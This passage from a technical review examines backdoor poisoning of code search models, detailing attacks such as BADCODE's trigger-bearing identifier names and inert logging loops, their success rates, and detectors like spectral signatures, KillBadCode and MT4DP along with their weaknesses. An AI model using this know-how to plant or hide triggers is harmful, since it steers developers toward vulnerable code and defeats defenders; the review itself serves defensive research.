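ANR = (1/|Q|) Σ Rank(q, c′) / |C| × 100%

An ANR near 50% means the trigger made little difference, and a lower ANR means a stronger attack. They measured ordinary accuracy with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average across queries of 1/rank for the correct function. If the correct function comes first for one query and fourth for another, the MRR is (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.625.

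The table shows the results for "file" when the trigger, the fixed loop, was in every training function whose comment contained that word. The Transformer is a small model of the type used in most current language models, and CodeBERT is a larger, pre-trained model of the same type.

| Model | ANR before | ANR after | Moved into the top five | MRR before | MRR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (BiRNN) | 50.37% | 4.43% | 72.96% | 0.1906 | 0.1640 |
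| Transformer | 48.86% | 7.91% | 5.21% | 0.5783 | 0.5766 |
| CodeBERT | 43.81% | 29.07% | 0% | 0.9292 | 0.9177 |

An operator who checked only the MRR would have little reason to suspect an attack. The largest drop, on the recurrent network, may be mostly due to chance, since the other 15 poisoned versions of that network scored between 0.1814 and 0.2020.

On CodeBERT the snippet only reached the top third of the list, too low for any developer to find it. But an attacker would do better with a snippet that nearly answers the query already than with one from the middle of the list. In one example, a developer uses the Transformer model to search for code that removes a file without raising an error if the file is missing. One of the results passes the file name to the operating system's command line, which could let a malicious user run other commands. Adding the trigger moved this result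 from ninth place to first.

The attack generally grew stronger as more data was poisoned. On the recurrent network, poisoning a quarter of the "file" examples (1.6% of all the training data) gave an ANR of 14.0%, and poisoning all of them gave 4.4%. The share of snippets that reached the top five rose from 0.3% to 73.0%, mostly when the last quarter of the examples was poisoned. On CodeBERT, the ANR fell from 45.3% to 39.3%, rose to 44.2% and then fell to 29.1%. Wan and colleagues concluded that CodeBERT is relatively robust, but its robustness depended on the target word. When all the "data" examples were poisoned, its ANR was 13.8%.

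Full poisoning is also more than most attackers could manage. Someone who can only add code to GitHub can't put a trigger into other people's functions, so some clean "file" examples would remain in the data. The results for poisoning a quarter or a half are probably closer to what such an attacker could achieve.

### A trigger inside a name

The logging loop is conspicuous because it adds several lines to a function that may have only two. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), Sun, Chen and colleagues instead put the trigger in the name of a function or variable. Their attack, BADCODE, adds a short ending to the name, much as a programmer might change `function()` to `function_aux()`, and the code runs exactly as before. They chose endings to suit each target word, which made the association between ending and word easier for the model to learn.

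Sun and colleagues tested the attack on two pre-trained models of code, CodeBERT and CodeT5, with the target words "file", "data" and "return". When every poisoned function had the same ending, the ANR averaged 11.13%, compared with 27.72% for the fixed logging loop and 47.36% with no attack. A mixture of five endings, which is harder to spot, averaged 23.24%. The MRR barely changed in any of these tests.

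The 11.13% is a best case, because for CodeBERT it includes only the most effective of the five endings tried for each word. All 15 endings averaged 17.94%, which is still a much stronger attack than the loop's 29.35% on the same model. An attacker could do the same and keep the best of several endings.

Even so, only 1.58% of the snippets moved from the middle of the list into the top five. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested snippets ranked 11th, just below the ten results that a search engine usually shows first. BADCODE moved 78.75% of these into the top ten and 40.06% into the top five, compared with 64.90% and 20.75% for the loop.

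BADCODE normally picks its target words from the 20 most frequent words in the comments, leaving out words such as "the". The list includes "file", "list", "string" and "path". However, the paper's opening example targets a word outside the 20, "URI", a term for web addresses and similar identifiers. In that example, a function that checks whether a URI is valid rises from 13th place to first. The function contains a real flaw from OAuthLib, a Python library, that an attacker could use to make a web application unavailable.

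The attacker can choose a word outside the list, although Sun and colleagues expect rare words to work badly because too few comments contain them. Their measurements cover only "file", "data" and "return", so one example is the only evidence of how strong the "URI" attack is. A defender who checked only the most frequent words would still miss that attack.

They also tested whether people could spot the triggers. Six computer science students worked in two groups of three, one taught about backdoors in images and the other about backdoors in text. For each attack, the groups judged 100 snippets by majority vote, 25 of which contained a trigger. The group taught about text found all 25 of the varied logging loops, with one false alarm. It found 10 of the 25 BADCODE triggers, and the other group found 8.

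The F1 scores for BADCODE were between 0.35 and 0.46, compared with 0.87 and 0.98 for the loop. Flagging every snippet would have scored 0.40. The students may have noticed something, because between 38% and 55% of the snippets they flagged for BADCODE were poisoned, compared with 25% of all the snippets. With so few snippets, some of that difference could be due to chance.

### Spectral signatures

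*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the detector that Wan and colleagues tried. A model that has learned a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, so the vectors it computes for poisoned examples should all shift in roughly the same direction, and the defender looks for that direction.

First, the defender trains a model on the suspect data. For all the examples with one label, such as every image labelled "bird", the defender takes the vector R(xᵢ) from one of the model's later layers and subtracts the average vector R̄. The next step is to find the direction v along which these centred vectors vary most, known as the top right singular vector. Each example's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction:

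τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

Suppose that 95 clean images lie within one unit of zero along v, with an average of zero, and five poisoned images lie at 10. The average of all 100 is 0.5. No clean image scores above 2.25, while each poisoned one scores 90.25. A defender who expects five poisoned images removes the seven with the highest scores, which are all five poisoned images and two clean ones.

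Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of poisoned examples and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. This condition is harder to meet when the attacker poisons fewer examples, because the minimum distance rises from about 11σ when 5% are poisoned to about 24σ when 1% are.

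In experiments on small colour photographs, 250 mislabelled images, 5% of one class, were enough to make the backdoor work about 90% of the time. The method removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them.

On code search, the highest recall Wan and colleagues got was 26.67%, with a false-positive rate of 4.59%, for the fixed loop on the recurrent network. In the other five tests, recall was between 3.10% and 9.76%. Recall and false-positive rates are calculated over training functions, not queries.

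Removing functions at random would, on average, make recall equal to the false-positive rate. In three of the six tests, the detector's recall was lower than its false-positive rate, so it did worse than random removal. For the fixed loop on CodeBERT, for example, it removed 6.10% of the poisoned functions and 8.63% of the clean ones.

Wan and colleagues blame the complexity of source code and the difficulty of choosing a layer that separates the poisoned examples. The lack of classes is probably another reason. A picture of an aeroplane labelled "bird" differs from the other examples in its class, but code search has no class labels, so Wan and colleagues ran the method on the whole training set at once. Functions differ in subject, length and style, and any of these may produce more variation than the trigger. The poisoned functions also aren't mislabelled, since each still does what its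 comment describes.

### Activation clustering and ONION

Activation clustering uses k-means to sort the same internal vectors into two groups. K-means starts with two centre points, assigns every vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. If one group is small enough, the defender treats it as poisoned.

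Sun and colleagues ran both detectors on the logging loops and on BADCODE. These are the results for CodeBERT with the target word "file".

| Attack | Clustering: recall | Clustering: false positives | Spectral: recall | Spectral: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loop | 32.76% | 35.49% | 7.84% | 7.60% |
| Varied loop | 27.22% | 34.67% | 7.66% | 7.76% |
| BADCODE, one ending | 16.61% | 27.43% | 5.25% | 7.67% |
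| BADCODE, five endings | 12.46% | 17.37% | 6.97% | 9.71% |

The 16 tests covered two models, two target words and four kinds of trigger. Activation clustering removed a larger share of clean functions than of poisoned ones in every test, and spectral signatures did so in 12. The clusters may reflect a real difference between functions, but that difference isn't the presence of a trigger.

ONION examines the wording of a text instead of a model's internal vectors. It uses a language model to calculate the text's perplexity, which is higher when the words are harder to predict. It then deletes one word at a time and records how far the perplexity falls:

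sᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is its perplexity without word i. Suppose a film review has a perplexity of 60. Removing one misplaced word lowers it to 25, and removing an ordinary one lowers it to 58. The scores are 35 and 2, so the misplaced word looks like a trigger.

Neither of the two attack papers tested ONION. *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a language model for code, flagging any function in which deleting some token (a short unit of code, such as a word, part of a name or a symbol) lowered the perplexity. Across five attacks on code search, ONION caught 43.12% of the poisoned functions on average and wrongly flagged 79.54% of the clean ones.

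The false alarms are so common because most functions contain at least one token that is slightly unexpected under the language model. Inert code can also escape detection. In one function that Yuan and colleagues examined, deleting any single token of the trigger raised the perplexity, while deleting the ordinary tokens `static` and `uint8_t` lowered it. A complete line of inert code is fairly predictable, and removing one token leaves a broken line that is less predictable.

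### The target word is not in the code

A code search backdoor links a word in the query to a pattern in the code. A detector that examines only the code can find the pattern at most, so the defender still doesn't know which queries the backdoor affects.

A defender could use the comments in the training data to compare how often each token appears in functions whose comments contain "file" and in functions whose comments don't. Under full poisoning with the fixed loop, the loop's tokens would appear in every function in the first group. But many harmless tokens would also stand out. Sun and colleagues found that "path", "open" and "error" are among the most frequent tokens in functions with "file" in the comment. A clean model also learns such associations, and some can resemble a backdoor.

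Counting also becomes harder when the attacker varies the trigger or poisons fewer examples, and it requires the training data, which a company that only uses the model may not have.

### Better settings for spectral signatures

Some of the poor results may come from how researchers used the detectors. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* that studies of poisoned code usually run spectral signatures with the same settings, using ten directions instead of one and removing 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples.

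They tried 28 settings against nine attacks, which combined three kinds of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The settings differed in the number of directions, the model that computed the vectors and the share of data removed. After each removal they retrained the model and measured how often the attack still worked.

With 1% of the data poisoned, the usual setting stopped all three attacks. The best setting made the most difference at 5%, where it cut the success rate of the attack using inert code that varied between functions from 100% to 4.29%. At 10%, it cut the same attack's success rate only from 100% to 99.02%. Le and colleagues describe the usual setting as suboptimal in six of the nine cases, but their results show a lower success rate with another setting in only five.

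A defender would struggle to reproduce these gains because the best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know, and Le and colleagues found the best settings by measuring attacks they had planted. They suggest estimating the rate from the model's test results. A model that scores far above its published benchmark on the suspect data may have been trained on a lot of poisoned data.

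The experiments also covered only code summarisation, in which a model writes a description of a function. Every poisoned example had the same false description, that the function loads safely from disk. This gives them something like a shared class label, which poisoned examples in code search lack. Wan and colleagues had used a single direction rather than the usual ten, on data with about 6% poisoned. Le and colleagues found that fewer directions worked slightly better on average at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, so the usual choice of ten can't explain the earlier failure on code search.

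They also found that a detector's recall was a poor guide to whether the attack survived, with a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better guide, at 0.76. A detector can catch most of the poisoned examples and still leave enough for the backdoor to work. This makes little difference to the conclusions about the two attack papers, because the detectors there usually left more than 80% of the poisoned functions in place.

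### KillBadCode: adding up the evidence from every function

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents KillBadCode, a detector that uses ONION's idea of deleting one token at a time but adds up the results for each token over the whole training set instead of judging each function separately. Three of the nine researchers had also worked on BADCODE.

It begins with a small set of functions that the defender knows to be clean. From these it builds a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it. For code search, this takes 14 seconds. The model measures how unpredictable a function is by its cross-entropy, the average of −log P over its n tokens:

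e = −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₃, xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₁)

KillBadCode calculates e for every function in the suspect training data, then deletes each token in turn and recalculates it. If e falls, KillBadCode adds the decrease to that token's running total. Finally, it removes every training example that contains any of the ten tokens with the highest totals.

Adding up the drops in cross-entropy across functions can reveal a trigger that doesn't stand out in any one function. Suppose deleting the trigger `rb` lowers the cross-entropy by 0.3 in each of 2,500 poisoned functions, and deleting the ordinary token `hex` lowers it by 0.8 in each of 100 clean ones. ONION would rank `hex` as more suspicious, but KillBadCode would rank `rb` higher because its total is 750, compared with 80 for `hex`. Sun and colleagues saw this reversal with the same two tokens in their data.

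A simple model suits this purpose better than a powerful one. In a test on a different task, finding defective code, the 4-gram model detected every poisoned example and wrongly removed 3.81% of the clean ones. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with CodeLlama, a large language model for code, the false-positive rate rose to 92.87%. They think a large model uses the rest of the function to interpret an unfamiliar token, so it assigns the trigger a higher probability than the 4-gram model does.

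Yuan and colleagues extended the method and renamed it DetBadCode. They report results for the original version on code search, with 1% of 251,820 training examples poisoned and "file" as the target word.

| Attack | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BADCODE, one ending | 100% | 1.11% |
| BADCODE, five endings | 100% | 1.38% |
| Fixed inert code | 100% | 3.10% |
| Varied inert code | 100% | 4.69% |
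| Renamed variables | 100% | 20.31% |

The attacks failed on a model trained on the remaining data. The average ANR rose from 5.03% to 55.34%, while the MRR stayed at about 0.80. Cleaning the data took 43 minutes, whereas spectral signatures and activation clustering each took more than seven hours, mostly to train the poisoned model.

Yuan and colleagues report a precision that is too high for this experiment. They give 99.11% for BADCODE with one ending. But 1% of the data is about 2,518 poisoned examples, and a false-positive rate of 1.11% means the detector also flags about 2,767 clean ones, so precision should be about 48%. For renamed variables they report 83.36%, but it should be about 5%. Their figures would fit a dataset in which half of the examples were poisoned.

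Low precision does less harm here than in a live search service, where every false alarm affects a developer's results. Removing a clean function from the training data loses one example out of a quarter of a million. Losing a fifth of the data, as in the last row, is more serious, and Yuan and colleagues added two checks meant to reduce such losses. The first tests whether a token appears much more often with one label than another, and the second tests whether the token can be removed without breaking the code or changing its meaning. Together they reduced the false-positive rate for renamed variables to 14.02% but made no difference for BADCODE with five endings. The first check may contribute little in code search, because Yuan and colleagues define it for tasks with two labels.

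Their comparison with older detectors also needs care. For three of the five attacks on code search, the scores for spectral signatures and activation clustering match those in the BADCODE paper to two decimal places. The poisoning rate in that paper was about 6%, not 1%, so the matching scores are probably not new measurements.

KillBadCode depends heavily on the clean functions used to train its 4-gram model. About 2,000 are enough, and they can come from a different dataset in the same programming language. But in a test on code repair, recall fell from 100% to 0.11% when Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the supposedly clean code, which would be ten functions in a set of 2,000. Once the trigger is in the training data, the model no longer scores it as unusual.

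The detector's recall also depends on how it divides code into tokens. On defective code, recall averaged 100% with CodeLlama's tokens and 8.37% with CodeBERT's. CodeBERT's tokens are coarser, so a trigger can remain hidden inside a longer one.

An attacker who knows about KillBadCode could choose triggers that look more natural. Yuan and colleagues tried two such attacks on code search, and KillBadCode still caught about 94% of the poisoned functions. At a 1% poisoning rate, roughly 150 poisoned functions remain in the training data, and recall doesn't measure whether that is enough to keep the backdoor working.

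Very common tokens seem to be a poor choice for the attacker. An attack using "get", which already appears in 61.48% of the Python functions, failed with an ANR of 52.14%. Yuan and colleagues expect more trouble from attacks that change the style or structure of the code without inserting an unusual token.

### What each detector needs

| Detector | Suspect training data | Code known to be clean | Model's internal vectors | Other requirements |
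|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Yes | No | Yes | An estimate of how much is poisoned |
| Activation clustering | Yes | No | Yes | A size limit for the suspicious group |
| ONION | Only the function to check | No | No | A separate language model that is free of the backdoor |
| KillBadCode | Yes | About 2,000 functions | No | The number of tokens to treat as triggers |

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and ONION are label-free in the sense used in this report, but they performed badly on code search. KillBadCode performed much better, but it isn't label-free because it needs clean functions that someone has vouched for.

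KillBadCode and spectral signatures also can't show whether a dataset is poisoned. KillBadCode picks ten tokens from any dataset, and spectral signatures remove a fixed share of the examples, so both would discard functions from a clean training set. This is acceptable as a precaution before training, since losing those examples does little harm, but it doesn't show whether an existing model has been poisoned.

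A company that trains its own model can use any of the four detectors in the table. One that downloads a finished model often has no access to the training data, which rules out all of them except ONION. It could run ONION on the functions in its own codebase, but ONION would flag about four in every five clean ones. It could instead test how the model responds to queries, as Chen and colleagues do in MT4DP.

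## July 2025: a metamorphic relation for poisoned code search

Chen and colleagues describe MT4DP as the first use of metamorphic testing to detect data poisoning in code search models. MT4DP removes a possible target word from the query and measures how much the search results change, whereas older detectors examine only the code.

### The relation and the pilot experiment

The relation is that a code search model should return consistent, though not necessarily identical, results for two queries with the same meaning. If it doesn't, the source query may have activated a backdoor.

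When the two rankings agree, either both queries activated the backdoor or neither did. Chen and colleagues try to stop the follow-up query from activating it by choosing a rare replacement word. A rare word is unlikely to be a target because an attacker gains little from targeting a word that few developers type.

Before building the detector, the researchers ran a pilot experiment to test whether a backdoor makes rankings less stable. They trained one model on clean data and another on data poisoned with Wan and colleagues' attack. They took 100 queries containing the target word and made a second version of each by replacing that word with a synonym. Both models searched the same 1,719 snippets, 100 of which contained the trigger. For each pair of queries, the researchers measured how far the top 50 snippets moved between the two rankings. The average rank change was 100.8 in the poisoned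 model and 86.9 in the clean one.

The poisoned model's results moved only 16% more than the clean model's. The difference is in the expected direction, but most of the movement happens without any backdoor. The pilot also compared only one model of each kind. Two clean models can rank results differently if their training starts from different random values, and a single pair can't show how much of the gap comes from that.

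It's unclear what the two averages measure. A snippet that stays within the top 50 can move at most 49 places, so 100.8 can't be the average movement of one snippet inside that list. The researchers may have used each snippet's new position among all 1,719, or added up the movements of all 50. If they added them up, the average snippet moved about 2.0 places in the poisoned model and 1.7 in the clean one.

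### Choosing which words to test

MT4DP starts by counting the words in all the queries and treating the ten most frequent as suspicious. In the Python part of CodeSearchNet, these are "param", "given", "list", "file", "return", "data", "object", "string", "value" and "function". Their counts range from 33,102 for "param" to 20,568 for "function".

The queries in this dataset are comments on functions, which probably explains why "param" comes first. Python programmers use it as a tag when they document a function's inputs, but few people would type it into a search box. An operator with a log of real searches might get a different ten. They could use the log to find the words developers use most, and the comments to find the words an attacker could most easily poison.

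MT4DP tests only the ten target words on its list. The list omits "path", which is among the 20 words from which BADCODE picks its targets. If an attacker has chosen "path" and a developer searches for "build a file path", MT4DP replaces "file" but leaves "path" in the query, so the attacker's snippet can stay near the top every time.

The same would happen with Sun and colleagues' "URI" example, "return whether the given URI is valid". MT4DP would test this query because it contains both "return" and "given", but replacing either word would leave "URI" in place.

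A defender can lengthen the list but would then have to test more queries. The list doesn't have to grow indefinitely, since Sun and colleagues expect rare words to make poor targets. They don't give a minimum frequency, so it is unclear where a defender could safely stop.

A query can also contain two suspect words, as "Get file from data dump" does. If "file" is the target, replacing it should disturb the ranking, but replacing "data" leaves the backdoor active in both the original and the modified query. Each verdict therefore applies to one word in a query, and the same query could fail the test for "file" and pass it for "data".

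### Replacing the word with a synonym

For each suspect word, Chen and colleagues collect 20 rare words with a similar meaning. The code search model turns each candidate into a vector, and they choose the one whose vector is most similar to the suspect word's. They do this to preserve the query's meaning as the model represents it, so that a clean model's ranking changes as little as possible.

This method uses the suspect model's own vectors to choose the synonym, which may hide the poisoning. Poisoning trains the model to place comments containing "file" close to code containing the trigger. If the model gives "document" almost the same vector as "file", a query with "document" may also land close to the trigger. The attacker's snippet would then keep its rank and the query would pass the test. Choosing the nearest candidate reduces false alarms but makes such misses more likely. A defender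 could instead choose the synonym with a thesaurus or an unrelated language model, but that replacement might change a clean model's ranking more.

### Replacing the word with a mask

MT4DP also makes a second follow-up query by replacing the suspect word with a mask, a special token that marks a gap in the text. Many language models learn by filling such gaps from the surrounding words, so Chen and colleagues argue that a model can infer the missing meaning and the query as a whole will keep its sense. An attacker is also unlikely to choose the mask as a target.

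They write this token as `[MASK]`. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) uses the same notation to describe how the model was trained, but CodeBERT's software recognises a different token. CodeBERT has the same architecture as RoBERTa, an earlier language model for ordinary text, whose default mask is `<mask>`, according to Hugging Face's *RoBERTa* documentation. The example on Microsoft's *CodeBERT-base-mlm* page, for a version of CodeBERT trained only to fill gaps, loads RoBERTa's tokenizer and uses `<mask>`. *μBERT* (2022), which uses CodeBERT to put small artificial faults into programs, also uses the angle-bracket form.

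If MT4DP's code inserts the square-bracket form as plain text, CodeBERT's tokenizer will split it into ordinary pieces, and the model will receive a few odd characters instead of a marker for a missing word. The brackets may only be shorthand in the paper, as they seem to be in Feng and colleagues', with the code inserting the correct token. Either way, "file" disappears from the query and the backdoor loses its target word. The token affects only whether the model processes the rest of the query as a sentence with a word missing.

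Even with the correct token, CodeBERT may not recover the masked word. Feng and colleagues tested the gap-filling version on comments with a word such as "maximize", "minimize", "less" or "greater" removed. The model saw the rest of the comment and the complete function, and chose between four options. It was right 74.53% of the time. A search query is shorter than most comments and doesn't come with the function it describes. If "file" is masked, "Get file from data dump" could be a request for a table, a record or an image.

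The version of CodeBERT that Microsoft recommends for code search was also trained to spot words that another model had replaced. Developers then train it further on pairs of comments and functions, which normally contain no masks. This may weaken whatever it learned about filling gaps.

The argument doesn't apply to the recurrent network, one of the models in the experiments. Wan and colleagues describe it as two encoders that learn to give matching comments and functions similar vectors. It never learns to fill gaps, so a mask is just an unfamiliar word. MT4DP still got its best scores on this model, which suggests that removing the target word matters more than whether the model can guess it.

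### Ranking the same 50 snippets three times

The model runs a normal search with the source query, and MT4DP keeps the top 50 snippets. It then calculates each snippet's similarity to the two follow-up queries and re-ranks the snippets for each query. This gives three rankings of the same 50 snippets.

Limiting the test to 50 snippets reduces the computation it needs. If the model encodes queries and code separately, each follow-up query requires one new vector and 50 comparisons. The reduction is larger for a cross-encoder, which processes the query and code together, as CodeBERT did in Feng and colleagues' main code search experiment. For the two follow-up queries, it would process 100 pairs instead of the 3,438 needed to search all 1,719 snippets twice.

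The fixed set of 50 results also limits how much movement MT4DP can measure. If the attacker's snippet ranks first for the source query and would rank 900th in a full search for the follow-up, it can fall only to 50th. A snippet that starts in 40th place can fall no more than ten places. Results outside the top 50 that the follow-up query would have retrieved have no effect.

### The hybrid similarity variation

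MT4DP's score combines changes in rank with changes in similarity. Let R and S be a snippet's rank and similarity for the source query. Let R₁ and S₁ be the values for the synonym query, and R₂ and S₂ the values for the masked query. For each follow-up query k, which is 1 or 2, MT4DP calculates:

Aₖ = |R − Rₖ|

Bₖ = |S − Sₖ|

Hₖ = Aₖ^0.7 × Bₖ^0.3

Chen and colleagues call A the absolute similarity variation, although it measures ranks, and B the relative similarity variation. They include B because a query can change a snippet's similarity without changing its rank. The hybrid similarity variation (HSV) of the snippet is the product of the two results:

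HSV = H₁ × H₂

Rank changes affect the HSV more than similarity changes do because their exponent is larger. Doubling both rank changes multiplies the HSV by about 2.6, compared with about 1.5 for doubling both similarity changes.

MT4DP then rescales the HSVs of all the snippets for all the queries to lie between 0 and 1:

h = (HSV − lowest HSV) / (highest HSV − lowest HSV)

A query's score is the average h of its 50 snippets. The threshold t is the average score of all n queries:

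t = (1/n) Σ score(qᵢ)

MT4DP flags a query as poisoned if its score is at or above t.

The following table applies the HSV formula to four snippets with invented similarity scores. Ranks are in brackets.

| Snippet | Source query | Synonym | Mask | HSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's snippet | 0.80 (1) | 0.55 (4) | 0.60 (4) | 1.90 |
| A | 0.72 (2) | 0.70 (1) | 0.69 (1) | 0.11 |
| B | 0.68 (3) | 0.67 (2) | 0.62 (3) | 0 |
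| C | 0.65 (4) | 0.62 (3) | 0.66 (2) | 0.14 |

The attacker's snippet falls three places both times, and its similarity drops by 0.25 the first time and 0.20 the second. Its HSV is far higher than the others' and accounts for most of the query's average, which is 0.54 before rescaling.

Snippet B rises one place with the synonym but keeps its rank with the mask, so A₂ is 0 and the whole product is 0. The same is true of any snippet that keeps its rank in either follow-up list, however far it moves in the other. Chen and colleagues wanted B, the similarity change, to register changes too small to affect the ranking, but when the rank stays the same, B is multiplied by zero.

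Because of the multiplication, a snippet counts only if both follow-up queries move it. A badly chosen synonym may move many harmless snippets, and multiplying excludes those that the mask leaves in place. In tests on CodeBERT, combining the two kinds of replacement worked better than using either alone.

The drawback is that the attacker needs only one of the two replacements to leave the snippet's rank unchanged. Suppose the snippet falls from first to 40th when "document" replaces "file", but stays first when the mask replaces it. This could happen if the rest of the query describes the snippet very well. The snippet then adds nothing to the score, despite falling 39 places with the synonym. Adding H₁ and H₂ would preserve this evidence but also let in more false alarms from poor synonyms.

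### A query that MT4DP flagged

Chen and colleagues give the example of the query "Get file from data dump" on a model in which "file" was the target word. For the source query, the snippet with the trigger ranked 25th, with a similarity of 0.64. It fell to 34th with the synonym, with a similarity of 0.31, and to 36th with the mask, with a similarity of 0.46.

The synonym therefore moved the snippet nine places and changed its similarity by 0.33:

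H₁ = 9^0.7 × 0.33^0.3 ≈ 4.66 × 0.72 ≈ 3.34

The mask moved it 11 places and changed its similarity by 0.18:

H₂ = 11^0.7 × 0.18^0.3 ≈ 5.36 × 0.60 ≈ 3.20

The snippet's HSV is about 3.34 × 3.20, or 10.7. Rescaling and averaging over all 50 snippets gave the query a score of 0.11, above the threshold of 0.09, so MT4DP flagged it.

The starting rank comes from the experiment's design, in which the researchers inserted the trigger into the snippet ranked 25th for each poisoned query. A working backdoor should have lifted that snippet above 25th place, so its source rank may have been measured before the insertion, or the backdoor may have had little effect on this query.

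The attacker's snippet can't have contributed much to the score of 0.11. Rescaling gives every snippet a value of at most 1, and the query's score is an average over 50 snippets, so one snippet can add at most 1/50, or 0.02. The other 49 must have contributed at least four-fifths of the score. The attacker's snippet would add the full 0.02 only if it had the highest HSV of any snippet for any query. That is unlikely, since a snippet that moved 20 places in both lists, with similarity changes of 0.2, would have an HSV of about 25. Each snippet that the attacker's snippet passed on its way down rose one place, which adds only a little more.

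So removing "file" shifted the whole list, and this general movement accounted for most of the score. Poisoning may have made the model more sensitive to the word. But "file" also carries a lot of information about what the developer wants, and removing it could shuffle a clean model's results too. A word such as "given" carries much less, so queries tested for "given" would tend to have low scores whether or not the model was poisoned. Running the same query through a clean model would help separate these explanations, as Chen and colleagues did in their pilot, but the detector has no clean model to use.

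### What follows from using the mean as the threshold

Poisoned queries are a small minority, so Chen and colleagues were concerned that a fixed threshold would favour the majority class and chose the mean instead. The mean is also practical because anyone can calculate it without labels.

However, MT4DP always flags at least one query, even on a clean model, because its threshold is the mean score and the highest score can't be below the mean. Suppose four queries on a clean model score 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.07. The mean is 0.03, so MT4DP flags the last one. If all four scores were identical, it would flag every query.

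MT4DP flags about half the queries if the scores are symmetrical around the mean, and fewer if a few very high scores pull the mean up. Neither result shows whether the model has a backdoor, so a company can't decide whether to release it by checking for flagged queries.

The overall amount of movement has no effect either. If every HSV were ten times as large, the threshold would be too, and MT4DP would flag the same queries. The rescaling step never changes a verdict because it applies the same subtraction and division to every HSV, and therefore to their mean.

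The pilot and the detector make different comparisons. In the pilot, the evidence for a backdoor was that the poisoned model's results moved more than the clean model's. The detector compares queries only with other queries on the same model, so it assumes that results move more for queries containing the target word than for queries containing other common words. The pilot didn't test this assumption, because all its source queries contained the target word.

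Whether a query passes also depends on the other queries in the set. Suppose clean queries average 0.08 and poisoned ones 0.18. If 10% of the queries are poisoned, the threshold, which is the mean score, is 0.09, and a query that scores 0.11 fails. If half are poisoned, the threshold rises to 0.13 and the same query passes. A defender who tested only queries containing the real target word would be comparing poisoned queries with each other, and many would score below the mean and pass.

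A live search service has another problem, because a single query provides no mean to compare it with. The operator would have to calculate the threshold from past queries and store it, together with the highest and lowest HSVs used for rescaling. With a stored threshold, a new batch could have no flagged queries. But if the model was already poisoned when the operator calculated the threshold, the poisoned queries would have raised it.

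An operator with a clean model could set the threshold so that only 1% of that model's queries exceed it, much as STRIP does with clean images. A suspect model could then pass with few or no flags. The test would also no longer be label-free.

### Finding the target word and the trigger

To identify the target word, Chen and colleagues count how many of each suspect word's 100 queries MT4DP flags, and presume that the word with the most flags is the target. In their experiment with renamed identifiers on CodeBERT, this method correctly identified "file".

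The mean threshold is less of a problem here than for individual verdicts because all ten words share it, but words that matter more to a query's meaning still have an advantage.

Next, they look for the trigger in the search results for queries that contain the presumed target. They tested three kinds of trigger, and the way they search depends on the kind:

- For inert code, they look for sequences of code that many of the results share and keep the top three as suspects. The real trigger came first.
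- They use the same method for constant unfolding, an attack that replaces a fixed value with an equivalent expression, such as 20 with 4 × 5. The real trigger came second.
- For renamed identifiers, they count the names of functions and variables and keep the three most frequent. The real trigger wasn't even among the top 50.

The defender doesn't know in advance which kind of trigger the attacker used, so in practice they would have to try both searches.

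To confirm a suspected trigger, the researchers delete it from the snippets, recalculate the similarities with the source query and measure the change with HSV. If the score is above the threshold, they treat the deleted code as the trigger. This amounts to another metamorphic relation, which changes the code but keeps the query. Deleting a loop that never runs doesn't change what a function does, so a clean model should rank the function about the same. In the "data dump" example, this check confirmed "file" as the target word and the logging loop as the trigger.

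Chen and colleagues report that removing the real triggers pushed the score above the threshold. The check would be more convincing if they had also shown that removing harmless code suspected of being a trigger did not have the same effect. For instance, many functions that work with files share code that opens a file. Deleting that code changes what the function does, so even a clean model should rank the function differently.

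The deletion check couldn't help with renamed identifiers because the real trigger was never on the list of suspected triggers. Chen and colleagues explain that ordinary code repeats many names, so a trigger's count doesn't stand out. Unrelated functions are unlikely to contain the same logging loop by chance because the loop is long, but a short name can recur for many reasons other than poisoning.

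BADCODE's endings make counting harder still, because the same trigger might produce `read_rb` in one function and `load_rb` in another. A program that counted whole names would split the trigger's total between them. Splitting names into parts would solve this, but "rb" would still have to stand out from ordinary words such as "path" and "name".

A search for the most frequent names will also tend to find the ones that work worst as triggers. Sun and colleagues tried "name", "error", "get" and "type", which are common both in functions about files and in functions about data. With these as triggers for "file" on CodeBERT, the average normalised rank was 49.39%, so the attack hardly moved the snippets from the middle of the list. BADCODE looks for tokens that often accompany the target word but are less common with other frequent words. Four of its choices, "rb", "xt", "il" and "ite", gave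 an average of 21.27%.

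## What the 2025 experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested MT4DP on models they had poisoned themselves, so they knew which queries the backdoor affected. MT4DP found between 42% and 64% of those queries on average, depending on the type of model, but most of its warnings were false alarms.

### How they set up the test

The researchers used Python functions from CodeSearchNet and three types of code search model: the recurrent network, CodeBERT and CodeT5. They attacked each type with fixed inert code, varied inert code, renamed identifiers and constant unfolding. Each attack targeted "file" in one model and "data" in another, making eight tests per model type and 24 in all.

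Each test used 1,000 queries, 100 for each of the ten frequent words. Of these, 100 were poisoned and 900 were clean. The researchers first checked that no query had a trigger in its top 50 results, then planted one in the 25th result for each poisoned query.

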